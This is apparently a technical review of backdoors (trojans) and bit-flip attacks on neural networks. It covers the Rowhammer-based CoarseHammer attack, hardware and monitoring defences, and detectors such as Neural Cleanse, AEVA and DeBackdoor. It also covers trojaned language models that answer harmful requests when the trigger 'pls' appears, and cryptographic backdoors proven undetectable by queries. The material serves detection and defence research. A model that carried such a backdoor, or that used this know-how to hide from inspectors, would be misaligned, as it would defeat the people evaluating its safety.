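CoarseHammer targets the high-precision blocks and can use a flip anywhere in them. In initial tests, which assumed ideal placement (every selected bit flips), the attack reduced six image and audio networks and four language models to random guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs. The limit was 32 flips for the image and audio networks and 64 for the language models. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips.

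The search for weak cells is also easier when an attacker can accept any bit. If one cell in 100 million is weak, the chance of at least one useful flip is 94.8% or more, compared with 0.26% for a single exact bit, calculated the same way. In simulations of such memory, CoarseHammer reduced networks to random guessing in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks never did.

Keeping the weights secret does not prevent this attack, because the attacker only has to know where the biases are. Their location depends on the architecture, which is often published and can also be learned through side channels. Training the model further after deployment changes the weights but leaves the biases in place. When the researchers kept training six networks during the attack, four still fell to random guessing in every run. The other two partly recovered between flips, but still fell to random guessing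 in 92% and 44% of runs.

Keeping the model in a TEE might not protect it either, because an attacker can use Rowhammer to change memory without reading it. Abumandour and colleagues did not test a model in a TEE, and they exclude accelerators that keep the biases in on-chip memory, where Rowhammer does not work.

### Phones, embedded devices and servers

The complete CoarseHammer attack took 24 to 32 seconds on an Intel server and brought the median accuracy of all ten models to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. The server's memory had about 37 weak cells per million, thousands of times as many as the sparsest memory in the simulations, so the test does not confirm that the attack works on memory with very few weak cells.

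Rowhammer research still concentrates on desktops and servers. In *Verified DRAM Address Mapping Reverse Engineering with Threshold Sweep*, Zhang and Harris (2026) worked out the memory layout of two small boards, a necessary step toward a Rowhammer attack, but reported no bit flips.

| Work | Hardware | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Abumandour and colleagues | Server | Rowhammer to ruin ten models |
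| Roy and colleagues | Desktop computer | Rowhammer to plant trojans |
| Kučerák and colleagues | USB accelerator for edge devices | Electromagnetic pulses |
| Another group's experiment, described in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* | 8-bit microcontroller | Laser faults in activation functions |
| Zhang and Harris | Jetson Orin Nano and Raspberry Pi 4B | Memory layout only |

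None of these tests used a phone. Phones are probably vulnerable too, since Heckel and colleagues list several generations of phone memory in which researchers have produced flips. They also list an earlier attack in which an ordinary Android app used Rowhammer to take full control of the device. Because phones run apps from many developers, an attacker could run code on one through an app, but would first have to break into a camera that runs only its maker's software.

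### Preventing and correcting flips

Many memory chips from DDR4 onward, the generation used in the server and desktop tests, monitor for hammering and recharge the rows at risk early. Researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that evade this protection. DDR5, the next generation, has a specification for counting each row's activations, but using it requires new hardware.

Software can keep different programs' data apart in memory. Abumandour and colleagues expect two such systems to stop their attack: ZebRAM, which can use up to half the memory for guard rows, and Citadel, which uses 7.2% on average. Roy and colleagues suggest never storing weights in pages with weak cells. Avoiding all such pages would rule out 7.1% of one of their memory modules and 60.9% of another.

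Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits. A common version adds 8 bits to every 64, which takes 12.5% more memory, and can correct one flipped bit and detect two. An attacker can defeat it by flipping more than two of the same 64 bits. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates Rowhammer attacks on servers with this protection. Correcting t flips takes about t · log₂ n check bits, where n is the number of data and check bits combined. Correcting four flips in 64 bits of data takes about 28 check bits, or 44% more memory.

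### Checksums and limits on values

A runtime checksum detects changes to weights in memory. The device stores the sum of a group of weights and recalculates it from time to time. For the 8-bit weights 5, −3 and 7, the sum is 9. If the top bit of the 5 flips, that weight becomes −123, the sum drops to −119 and the device raises an alarm. But if the top bit of the −3 also flips, that weight becomes 125 and the sum is 9 again. A hash, or a sum with secret multipliers, makes such cancellation much harder. The device also has to keep the reference value where the attacker cannot change it.

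Checking the weights more often takes more time, but the device can run on altered weights until the next check. At 30 frames per second, a camera that checks once a second may process up to 30 frames with altered weights.

Several checksum schemes save time by covering only the parts of a model that a gradient search would target. RADAR protects the top bits of 8-bit weights, HASHTAG checks the most sensitive layers, and NeuroPots checks decoy weights that attract the search. CoarseHammer targets parameters outside the weights that these schemes were designed around. Checking the biases too should add little overhead because there are so few of them, although Abumandour and colleagues did not test this.

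CoarseHammer was tested against range limits and multi-exit networks. Ranger, a range-limiting method, caps intermediate values at the largest one seen on sample training data. It made no difference to CoarseHammer's success rate, since an 8-bit network already limits values to almost the same range. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded at least 96.8% of the time on the other five networks.

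A multi-exit network has extra classifiers partway through and picks one at random for each input, so damage to a late layer affects only some answers. A gradient-guided attack needs up to 38.4 times as many flips against Aegis, a defence of this kind. Aegis raised the median number of flips needed by CoarseHammer only from four to six, because CoarseHammer mostly hits early layers that feed nearly every exit. Training the extra classifiers on CoarseHammer's flips raised the median to ten.

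### Monitoring the network's behaviour

A performance monitor looks for unusual patterns in the network's intermediate results, such as a layer with far fewer zeros than normal. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes building one into the accelerator. The monitor detected up to 98% of attacks on image classifiers and 74% to 95% on language models. Detection fell to 70% to 75% for flips in the mantissa, but those flips do the least damage.

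Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the monitor adds under 3% to energy use, under 4% to chip area and about 10% to running time, however many bits the attacker flips. These estimates and the detection rates come from different versions of the monitor. They measured detection in software on a workstation graphics card, using a combination of three classifiers. They estimated the overheads from a circuit design for a much smaller network, and do not report its accuracy separately.

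False alarms could be a problem in a car. In tests with one to eight random flips, the monitor raised them 2.9% to 4.2% of the time. At 3%, a monitor that checked each frame separately would raise almost one a second on a camera running at 30 frames a second. The tests also used attacks that ruin accuracy. A trojan like OneFlip's, which barely affects ordinary pictures, would probably be much harder to detect before the trigger appears.

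When the monitor finds a damaged layer, it resets extreme weights to the layer's average. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, close to its original 75.3%. But it raised a small Llama language model's accuracy only from 22% to 27%, far below its original 67.3%.

Reloading the model from an intact file is a more complete repair. It restored normal accuracy every time in tests by Kučerák and colleagues, who also suggest regularly running a known picture through the network to detect a collapse in accuracy. But an attacker whose program is still on the device can flip the bits again. Reloading also destroys the evidence. Roy and colleagues point out that an inspector who loads the stored file to search it for trojans examines a clean copy, even if the copy in the camera's memory had been misreading signs.

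## Searching for trojans with and without the weights

A hash cannot reveal a trojan that was already in the official release, so an inspector has to examine the model itself. Suppose a trojan makes the sign-reading camera report "speed limit 80" whenever a sign has a small yellow square on it. The inspector does not know the trigger, the answer it produces, or whether there is a trojan.

### Reconstructing the trigger

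Trigger inversion searches for a small input change that makes a model give the same output for many different inputs. A large enough change does this even in a clean model, such as covering a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign. In a model with a trojan, a much smaller change is enough.

The standard method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and others published in 2019. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, restate its objective. For each class c, the inspector looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

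Σ [ℓ(c, f((1 − m)·x + m·p)) + λ|m|],

summed over a set of clean pictures x. The mask holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the picture, and where it is 0, the picture stays as it was. The term ℓ is large when the model f does not answer c. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, which measures the size of the trigger, and λ sets how much size counts. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the pictures.

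With white-box access, the inspector can calculate the slope for every entry of m and p at once and move them all slightly in the direction that lowers the total. After many such steps for each class, the inspector compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose seven signs need masks of size 42, 38, 45, 40, 4, 41 and 44. The median is 41. The distances from it are 1, 3, 4, 1, 37, 0 and 3, and their median is 3. Each sign's anomaly index is

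|size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance),

where the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. The sign with a mask of size 4 has an index of 37 / 4.45 = 8.3, while no other sign exceeds 0.9. Detectors of this kind typically flag a class above a threshold of between 2 and 4.

The test relies on most classes being clean. If half the classes had triggers of their own, the median would be small too and none would stand out. The search also assumes that the trigger works on any picture. A yellow square that affects only stop signs would fail on most of the inspector's pictures, so the search would miss it.

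### Activations and the last layer

Activation analysis looks for a trojan in the network's intermediate results. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that can push many different pictures towards one answer. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues point out in *DeBackdoor* (2025) that this assumes the trigger works through only a few neurons. FreeEagle, which needs no pictures, uses gradients to construct intermediate results typical of each class and then looks for a class that behaves abnormally. Activation clustering groups the training pictures by the activations they cause. Stop signs that an attacker labelled "speed limit 80" tend to form a separate group from real speed limit signs. This method needs the poisoned training data, which a camera does not contain.

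Two scanners from May 2026 examine only the end of the network. For class i, the last layer usually computes the score

zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ,

where h holds the features that the earlier layers extracted. Suppose "stop" normally beats "speed limit 80" by 6 points on a stop sign. If the yellow square changes h by δ, the trojan works only when (w₈₀ − w_stop)·δ is greater than 6. Training on poisoned pictures therefore tends to enlarge the target's weights, or to raise its bias so that the gap is smaller.

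*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that these traces vary. In some models the target's average weight stood out, and in others only its bias or the spread of its weights did. The researchers' scanner, DFBScanner, combines several such measures and compares the result with a profile of clean models. It detected 97.17% of more than 5,000 trojaned models, including some with trojans planted by bit flips, and raised false alarms on 0.95% of clean models. It took about a millisecond per model without a graphics card. The researchers cite more than eight days for Neural Cleanse on a model with 250 classes.

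When trojans are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag more clean models than trojaned ones. If an app store scanned 100,000 models and 100 had trojans, DFBScanner would flag about 97 of those 100 and about 949 clean models. The store would therefore need to follow an alarm with a slower examination before accusing anyone.

HTell, the second scanner, feeds random numbers directly into the final part of the network, the head. A trojan tends to enlarge the region of feature space that leads to the target class, so an unusually large share of the random inputs ends up there. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* that HTell detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 trojaned models and falsely flagged 2.11% of about 700 clean ones.

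HTell does not read any weights, but it needs direct access to the head, which ordinary queries don't give because a picture has to pass through the earlier layers first. If the head is a single layer that returns scores, an inspector given this access could recover its weights exactly, as with any linear model. Partial sealing may also shut out both scanners. DarkneTZ, for example, keeps the last layer in the TEE, which hides the part of the network they examine.

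### How well the detection rates hold up

Researchers usually measure detection rates on trojans they planted themselves using published methods. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge tested detectors on trojans designed to be hard to find. The organisers started from clean networks and trained trojans into them while keeping each network similar to a clean one. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. MNTD, the third detector in the table, is a classifier trained on example models.

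| Detector | Main round | Final round, with trojans by a competing team |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 99.98% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |

In the final round, the established detectors performed close to chance, while the best entries were almost perfect. The entrants had a large collection of networks from the same source, labelled as clean or trojaned, which an inspector would not have. According to Popovic and colleagues, the top entry in the main round used a classifier trained on the weights of 1,000 such networks. An inspector with one camera and no examples of its maker's trojans is closer to the position of the established detectors.

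Locating the trigger was much harder than detecting the trojan. For the best entry, the overlap between the predicted and true trigger areas was 28.4% of their combined area.

Tests this demanding are unusual, according to *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, November 2025), a survey of 183 papers on trojan defences that also reports more than 3,000 new experiments. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny pictures, while only about 20% of the papers used the full-sized ImageNet collection. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. In the survey's experiments, selected defences performed substantially worse on harder pictures and stealthier attacks. DFBScanner and HTell were tested on many more networks and attacks than most defences, but a high detection rate on known attacks is still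 weak evidence of how well they would detect trojans from an attacker who has studied the scanner.

### Language models

For a language model, the trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (July 2026) published a collection of about 800 trojaned language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. In some of them, adding "pls" to a harmful request makes the model comply instead of refusing. The inspector in these tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

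Gradient-based searches for short text that produced the bad behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its rules, which also exist for clean models. Trigger inversion on pictures has the same problem, because the search accepts any input that produces the target behaviour.

A simple look-up did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words), plus the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they caused the behaviour. The trigger stood out wherever the trojan worked well. But the search requires 3.6 million responses, and a real inspector would not know whether the trigger was among the candidates or where in the prompt to put it. A two-token trigger would require testing 576 million pairs.

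Memorised training text could supply better candidates. Language models sometimes repeat training data word for word, and a model trained on poisoned examples may repeat some of them. An inspector could generate a large amount of text, look for phrases that recur near the suspect behaviour, and test them with the look-up. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model is clean, since it might not have memorised any poisoned examples.

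The look-up and the search for memorised text need only the model's responses, so both still work when the weights are sealed. Hughes and colleagues also found that poisoned models often became easier to jailbreak in general, and an inspector can notice this without finding the trigger.

### What a gradient costs in queries

When an image classifier's weights are hidden, an inspector can't scan its last layer or do most kinds of activation analysis. The inspector can still attempt trigger inversion by adding a candidate trigger to some pictures and checking how often it changes the classifier's output, but has to estimate each gradient from queries.

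A 32×32 colour picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. To estimate the slope for one of them, the inspector raises it slightly, lowers it slightly and compares the two results:

slopeᵢ ≈ [F(p + σeᵢ) − F(p − σeᵢ)] / 2σ.

Here F is the total that the search tries to reduce, σ is a small step, and eᵢ changes only the i-th number. All 3,072 slopes take 6,144 queries. A search of 1,000 steps for each of 10 classes therefore takes

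6,144 × 1,000 × 10 ≈ 61 million queries,

or 24 days at the camera's 30 frames a second. That is for one picture and leaves out the mask. Testing each candidate on 32 pictures, so that the trigger is not specific to one of them, would take more than two years. With the weights, a single backward pass through the network gives all the slopes for a picture, at the cost of a few ordinary runs.

Sampling reduces the number of queries by changing all the numbers at once. Suppose one random pattern of small changes raises the score for "speed limit 80" and another lowers it. The inspector moves the trigger towards the first and away from the second. With k random patterns ε₁ to εₖ, the estimate is

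gradient ≈ (1 / kσ) Σ F(p + σεⱼ) εⱼ.

Using 50 random patterns takes 50 queries instead of 6,144. The estimate is rough, since 50 random directions capture on average about 1.6% of the squared length of a gradient with 3,072 entries. The search can still make progress because the errors in successive steps tend to cancel while the useful part adds up.

### Searching with scores

B3D, the method by Dong and colleagues, applies this idea to the Neural Cleanse objective. It estimates the pattern's slopes from 50 random patterns. For the mask, it gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the trigger, draws 50 random masks, and raises the probabilities of pixels that appear in the more successful ones. Each step therefore evaluates the objective 100 times. With 32 pictures per evaluation, the same 1,000 steps and 10 classes would take 32 million queries, or 12 days on the camera. The inspector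 needs the model's scores and some clean pictures, although a version that generated its own pictures did almost as well.

DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, searches for triggers using a general technique called simulated annealing, without estimating gradients. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as moving a patch or recolouring a pixel. It keeps changes that improve the trigger, and early in the search it also keeps some that do not, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger.

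Counting how many of 32 pictures a trigger fools would hide small improvements, so DeBackdoor uses the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)),

where δ is the target's score minus the highest other score and λ controls the smoothing. The average rises as the trigger gets closer to working, even before any answer changes. A search takes 10,000 steps with 32 pictures, which is at least 320,000 queries per class. That takes about a minute on a server's graphics card but three hours on the camera, and about six days for 50 signs. The inspector also has to describe the kind of trigger to look for, such as a patch, a faint overlay or a distortion, and repeat the search for each kind.

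### Searching with labels only

Neither method works directly on a camera that displays only "stop", because both need the model's scores. AEVA uses only the predicted label (hard-label output). Guo, Li and Liu (2021) developed it partly for models on devices.

AEVA blends a picture of a stop sign with one of a "speed limit 80" sign until the model's answer is about to flip. It then tries small random changes to the blend, scores each one +1 if the model answers "80" and −1 otherwise, and averages the changes weighted by these scores to estimate a gradient. It follows the gradient to find a small change that makes the model classify the stop sign as "80". In a clean model this change spreads over the picture, but in a trojaned one it tends to concentrate where the trigger would be, producing a sharp peak.

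Testing one picture is not enough to detect a trojan reliably. In a model that Guo and colleagues examined, 47% of the peaks for the trojan's target class were no higher than those for clean classes. They therefore take the highest peak from several pictures. If the pictures are independent, the chance that none of six gives a higher peak for the target class is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. They then use the outlier test from Neural Cleanse to find any class with unusually high peaks.

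With 40 pictures from each of ten classes, AEVA runs 3,600 separate searches. Each gradient estimate uses 200 queries, so one step of every search takes 720,000 queries, or 6.7 hours on the camera. For 50 signs, the same step would take 7.6 days. An inspector could save time by using fewer starting classes, since AEVA still found most trojans in 200-class models with pictures from only eight classes.

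### Methods that need more than queries

MNTD uses very few queries but requires training many other models. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) train a large set of clean and trojaned models for the same task, then train a classifier to tell them apart by their scores on ten inputs, which are optimised together with the classifier. Inspecting the camera would take a third of a second, but the inspector would first have to train many sign recognisers. When the attacker knew the system and tried to evade it, a version with randomly chosen parts still achieved an AUROC of about 90%. MNTD's results in the Trojan Detection Challenge suggest that it does much worse when the trojans differ from those it learned from.

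*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) aims to work without clean pictures. It reconstructs typical pictures of each class from the model's scores, then trains a second network to generate triggers for all classes. The paper calls this a black-box method, but Dong and colleagues and Guo and colleagues disagree, because training the trigger generator requires the inspected model's gradients or parameters. An inspector with a sealed camera therefore could not use DeepInspect in its published form.

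The table compares what the five methods require and what their developers reported.

| Method | Output | Other requirements | Queries | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | Scores | Clean or generated pictures | 100 batches per step | 572 models | 96% to 100% correct |
| DeBackdoor | Scores | 32 clean pictures, list of trigger types | At least 320,000 per class | 5,400 models | AUROC of 100% in most tests |
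| AEVA | Labels | 40 clean pictures per class | 720,000 per step for ten classes | 1,440 models | 94% to 98% correct |
| MNTD | Scores | Small clean dataset, many reference models | 10 | Image, speech, text and tabular models | Average AUROC of 97% |
| DeepInspect | Scores | Gradients, according to its critics | Not applicable | Five trojaned benchmarks | No errors |

### Which triggers a query search can find

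Detection without the weights is only slightly less accurate than detection with them when the trigger is small, fixed and works on any picture. Guo and colleagues compared AEVA with Neural Cleanse and DL-TND, which both use gradients. The table gives the share of models that each method classified correctly, averaged over four kinds of attack.

| Classes | Neural Cleanse, with weights | DL-TND, with weights | AEVA, labels only |
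|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.2% | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| 200 | 94.8% | 99.3% | 98.0% |

B3D and Neural Cleanse also performed similarly. B3D correctly classified 97.5% of 200 models trained on small pictures, compared with 95% for Neural Cleanse, and both methods correctly classified all 172 road-sign models. The triggers were at most three pixels wide. With one-pixel triggers, B3D flagged the target class alone in only 10 of 43 road-sign models. In the other 33 it also flagged clean classes, possibly because the poisoning had weakened them too.

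Larger triggers are harder to find. AEVA's accuracy fell to about 72% as triggers approached 14 by 14 pixels in a picture 64 pixels wide, and it could not identify the target class with larger ones. Guo and colleagues consider such triggers impractical because people would notice them. That argument is reasonable for secretly edited pictures but less convincing for stickers on road signs, which drivers see often and have no reason to suspect.

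Large triggers also cause false alarms. DeBackdoor's AUROC fell to 90% on handwritten digits when patches could be up to 10 pixels wide and high on a 28-by-28 image, because a patch that size can make even a clean model read another digit as an 8. Similarly, a large enough patch can cover a stop sign with a picture of another sign.

AEVA's accuracy also fell when the same class had several triggers, to 81.7% with two and 48.3% with three. Adding up the five highest points instead of using only the highest raised those figures to 93.3% and 88.3%.

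Some trojans work on only one class, such as a yellow square that affects only stop signs. Popovic and colleagues compare detection rates for road-sign models, taking most of the figures for other methods from the FreeEagle paper. False-alarm rates were at most 5%.

| Trigger | Works on | Neural Cleanse, with weights | FreeEagle, with weights | DeBackdoor, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Any sign | 100% | 99% | 100% |
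| Overlay | Any sign | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Colour filter | Any sign | 51% | 100% | 96% |
| Patch | One kind of sign | 21% | 89% | 100% |
| Overlay | One kind of sign | 33% | 76% | 76% |
| Colour filter | One kind of sign | 4% | 84% | 74% |

DeBackdoor, which uses only queries, beats Neural Cleanse in four of the six rows. The difference comes from what each search assumes about the trigger, not from access to the weights, since an inspector with the weights can also run DeBackdoor. To look for triggers that affect only one kind of sign, an inspector has to search each ordered pair of signs separately. For 50 signs, that requires 2,450 searches and at least 784 million queries, which would take about 10 months on one camera.

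Input-specific triggers change with each picture. WaNet, for example, bends every picture slightly, changing different pixels by different amounts each time. In tests by Popovic and colleagues, AEVA did little better than guessing on WaNet, and B3D beat guessing only on handwritten digits. DeBackdoor separated clean and trojaned models perfectly, but it searched through distortions built with WaNet's own formula. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software and accept that it may miss a new kind of trigger until someone describes it.

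DeBackdoor's perfect separation also depends on the alarm threshold. For WaNet, the researchers used a threshold of 95%. Models with another input-specific trojan, LIRA, had average scores as low as 59.3%, so the same threshold would miss many of them. A lower threshold would cause false alarms in searches for large patches, where even clean models score close to 100%. An inspector with one camera and no clean models for comparison would not know which threshold to use.

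Semantic triggers are ordinary features of a scene. In one test, the trojan affected pictures of rams only when the animal stood in a green meadow. Neural Cleanse found none of these trojans and FreeEagle found 62%, while DeBackdoor found them all without false alarms. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one set of 20-class models. A green overlay can perhaps imitate a meadow, but a patch or overlay may not be able to imitate a trigger such as a cyclist next to a lorry. Attackers can also use cryptography to build trojans that no feasible number of queries will expose.

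### Screening pictures as they arrive

Another approach is to check each picture while the camera is in use. This can catch a trigger that earlier searches missed, and it does not need the weights.

STRIP blends the incoming picture with several others and checks how much the network's answers vary. A clean stop sign blended with other signs gives varied answers. If a strong trigger is present, the answer stays at "speed limit 80", which STRIP flags as suspicious. The method is weaker when the trojan affects only one kind of sign, because blending also disturbs the stop sign that the trojan depends on. In the road-sign tests that Popovic and colleagues report, STRIP's detection rate was 97% for patches that work on any sign and 10% for patches that work on only one kind.

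Dong and colleagues found STRIP no better than guessing on road signs, with an AUROC of 49.4%. The triggers were tiny, so STRIP's blending may have erased them. The researchers propose a different check for a model in which B3D has already found a trojan. It adds the recovered trigger to each incoming picture. The trigger completely changes a clean picture's scores but hardly affects those of a picture that already contains it. This check had an AUROC of 99.5% on road signs, but it cannot catch a trojan that B3D missed.

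Newer methods try to screen inputs with less prior knowledge. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) combines five measures of how the model responds to a picture and needs some clean examples. *Beyond Small Patches* (September 2026) introduced TRIM, which needs no clean examples. TRIM selects suspicious regions, replaces them with reconstructed content and checks whether the model's answer changes. If the answer changes, TRIM removes the region before the model gives its final answer.

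If the camera screens every frame by testing 20 blends of it, it has to run the network 21 times per frame instead of once, which is too much for a device that can only just manage 30 frames a second. Screening only the frames in which the camera is about to report a sign would take much less computing time. Months without an alarm do not show that the model is free of trojans, because the trigger may not have appeared yet. When it does appear, the screen has to detect it before the car acts on the network's output.

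## What queries cannot rule out

Suppose an inspector queries a sealed camera many times and finds no trojan. If the trigger appears in a fraction ε of the test pictures, and the camera misreads every picture that contains it, the chance that N independent tests all miss it is

(1 − ε)ᴺ.

If the trigger appears in one picture in a thousand (ε = 0.001), 1,000 tests miss it 37% of the time and 3,000 tests miss it 5% of the time. If N tests produce no failures, the inspector can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/N. Testing for a full day at 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million answers. Even if all of them are right, the trigger could still appear in one picture in 864,000, or three times a day at that frame rate.

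That bound holds only for pictures like those in the test. An attacker chooses when to put a trigger, such as a sticker, on a sign, so the trigger can appear in use even if it was absent from every test set.

Some triggers are too rare to find by chance. For example, a trojan could respond only to a sticker with 32 small squares in one particular arrangement of black and white. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible arrangements, so a million random ones have about a 0.02% chance of including the right one. Trying them all on one camera, at about 30 per second, would take four and a half years. With 64 squares, it would take almost 20 billion years.

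The query searches described earlier do much better than this because they exploit near misses. If each correct square raises the score for "speed limit 80" a little, an inspector who sees scores can flip one square at a time and keep the improvements, which takes 33 queries. A careful attacker therefore wants a trojan that does not respond to near misses at all.

### A trojan locked by a digital signature

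*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such a trojan, built with digital signatures, which phones use to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. A secret signing key is used to compute a string of bits, called a signature, for any message. Someone with only the matching verification key can check a signature but cannot produce one for a new message.

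For a classifier that answers +1 ("stop") or −1 ("not stop"), the construction has four steps:

1. The attacker generates both keys and keeps the signing key secret.
2. The attacker divides the bits of the input into a signature σ, one bit y for the desired answer, and the rest of the picture, w.
3. The attacker adds a circuit that verifies signatures to the original model h. The combined model outputs (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.
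4. To trigger the trojan on any picture, the attacker sets y, signs (w, y) and writes the result into σ.

A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. The bit y and a 512-bit signature fit into the lowest bits of 513 of them. This changes no value by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference nobody would see.

The combined model gives a different output from the original only when the input contains a valid signature, so an inspector who found such an input by queries would have forged a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add this trojan to a model trained by any procedure, and that no efficient algorithm can tell the two models apart by queries. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It also requires that the input has room for the signature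 and that the inspector has limited computing time.

A secret 512-bit password would hide the trojan from queries as well as a signature does, without any assumption about cryptography. The signature matters if the inspector can read the weights or has seen the trojan in use. The weights contain only the verification key, which does not help anyone make a triggered picture, and having one triggered picture does not help in making another. A person reading the weights may still notice the verification circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

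The attack suits an online loan application or an uploaded photograph better than a road sign, because noise in the camera's sensor would scramble the lowest bits of the sign's image. A sticker like a QR code could encode the signature in larger marks, with error correction. But the signature would have to cover only the sticker's own contents, because a camera never records the surrounding scene the same way twice. Anyone could then copy the sticker.

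Further training may not remove the trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Adding random noise to several copies of each picture and averaging the answers is more promising, and it works on a sealed model, but it fails if the attacker expects the noise and makes larger changes to the picture.

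An attacker who can only mislabel training data cannot plant a signature trojan. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if ordinary training can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, anyone else with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. Mislabelled data therefore cannot teach a model a rule that nobody can feasibly learn from examples, such as a signature check. In experiments on four language models, both attacker and defender could learn a simple secret rule, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard one.

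This result narrows the suspects to people who can write the weights or alter the network, such as suppliers, employees and makers of conversion software. It gives little direct help to an inspector with a sealed camera, who has no labelled examples of the trigger to learn from.

### Limits on every query strategy

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers how well any tester could estimate the harm that a model will do in use. The trigger appears in a fraction ε of test inputs but a fraction δ of real ones. The trojaned model behaves exactly like a safe one without the trigger, and always differently with it. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger. For a tester who draws m random test inputs, the expected error of any estimate, for the worse of the two models, is at least

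(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test picture in a million, but attackers put it on a tenth of the signs the camera sees in use. With L = 1 and 100,000 tests, the formula gives 2.3 percentage points. The true misreading rates are 0% for the safe camera and 10% for the trojaned one. A tester who has seen no failures can hardly do better than guess 5%, which is off by 5 points either way, more than twice the formula's figure.

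A second theorem covers a tester who chooses each query in light of the earlier answers. Srivastava spreads the trigger inputs at random over all possible inputs, so every new query has the same chance ε of success whatever the strategy. The minimum error is then

(εL / 4)(1 − mε).

In the same example, this is a negligible 0.00002 percentage points or so. A trigger scattered at random is as rare on the road as in the laboratory, so missing it does little harm. The theorem does show that clever searching doesn't help without near misses to guide it.

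The attacker needs a secret to make a trigger both impossible to find and common in use. In Srivastava's third construction, the input has two parts, x and π, and the trojan fires when f(π) = x. The function f is hard to reverse without extra information called a trapdoor, which the attacker has and can use to compute a suitable π for any x. An inspector limited to queries has a negligible chance of finding a matching pair.

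This theorem requires that the inspector cannot compute f. An inspector who found f in the weights could trigger the trojan by choosing π first, calculating x = f(π) and submitting the pair. With a signature trojan, finding the verification key would not be enough to trigger it.

### How much a wrong answer reveals

Failed guesses can also be informative. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) imagine an inspector who knows that a model contains one of H possible trojans and how each responds to every candidate trigger. The inspector wants to find any trigger that works in as few queries as possible.

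If the inspector learns only whether a candidate produced the attacker's answer, each failure rules out one trojan, and the worst case takes H − 1 queries. Seeing the class label can reveal more. A wrong candidate might make the camera output "no entry" for half of the possible trojans and "give way" for the other half, so one query halves the list. But if the label would differ for only one trojan, the query might rule out only that one.

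Hwang and Seok built a family of models for each case. The two families match in how often every trigger works and in how often each query returns each label, but the best strategy for one needs far more queries than the best strategy for the other. The last row of the table applies their formulas to a much larger family.

| Possible trojans | Queries, informative labels | Queries, uninformative labels | Queries, yes or no only |
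|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

They also trained 168 image classifiers to behave like the models in the first three rows. All 6,048 responses they checked matched the design, and ordinary accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of a clean model's. Trojans with these properties can therefore exist in real networks, though the experiment does not show how common they are.

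Accepting some risk of failure does not help much. With yes-or-no answers, an inspector still needs about H/2 queries for a 50% chance of success. If the camera reads a sign normally whenever the 32-square sticker is wrong, each query gives only a yes-or-no answer, and reaching that 50% chance takes more than two years. A real inspector would also have no list of possible trojans.

### Trojans that reading the weights does not reveal

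White-box access would expose some of these trojans, but others are provably hidden from it. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example based on random Fourier features, a fast way to train a simple classifier. The classifier computes

sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))),

and training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The vectors gᵢ are random and never change.

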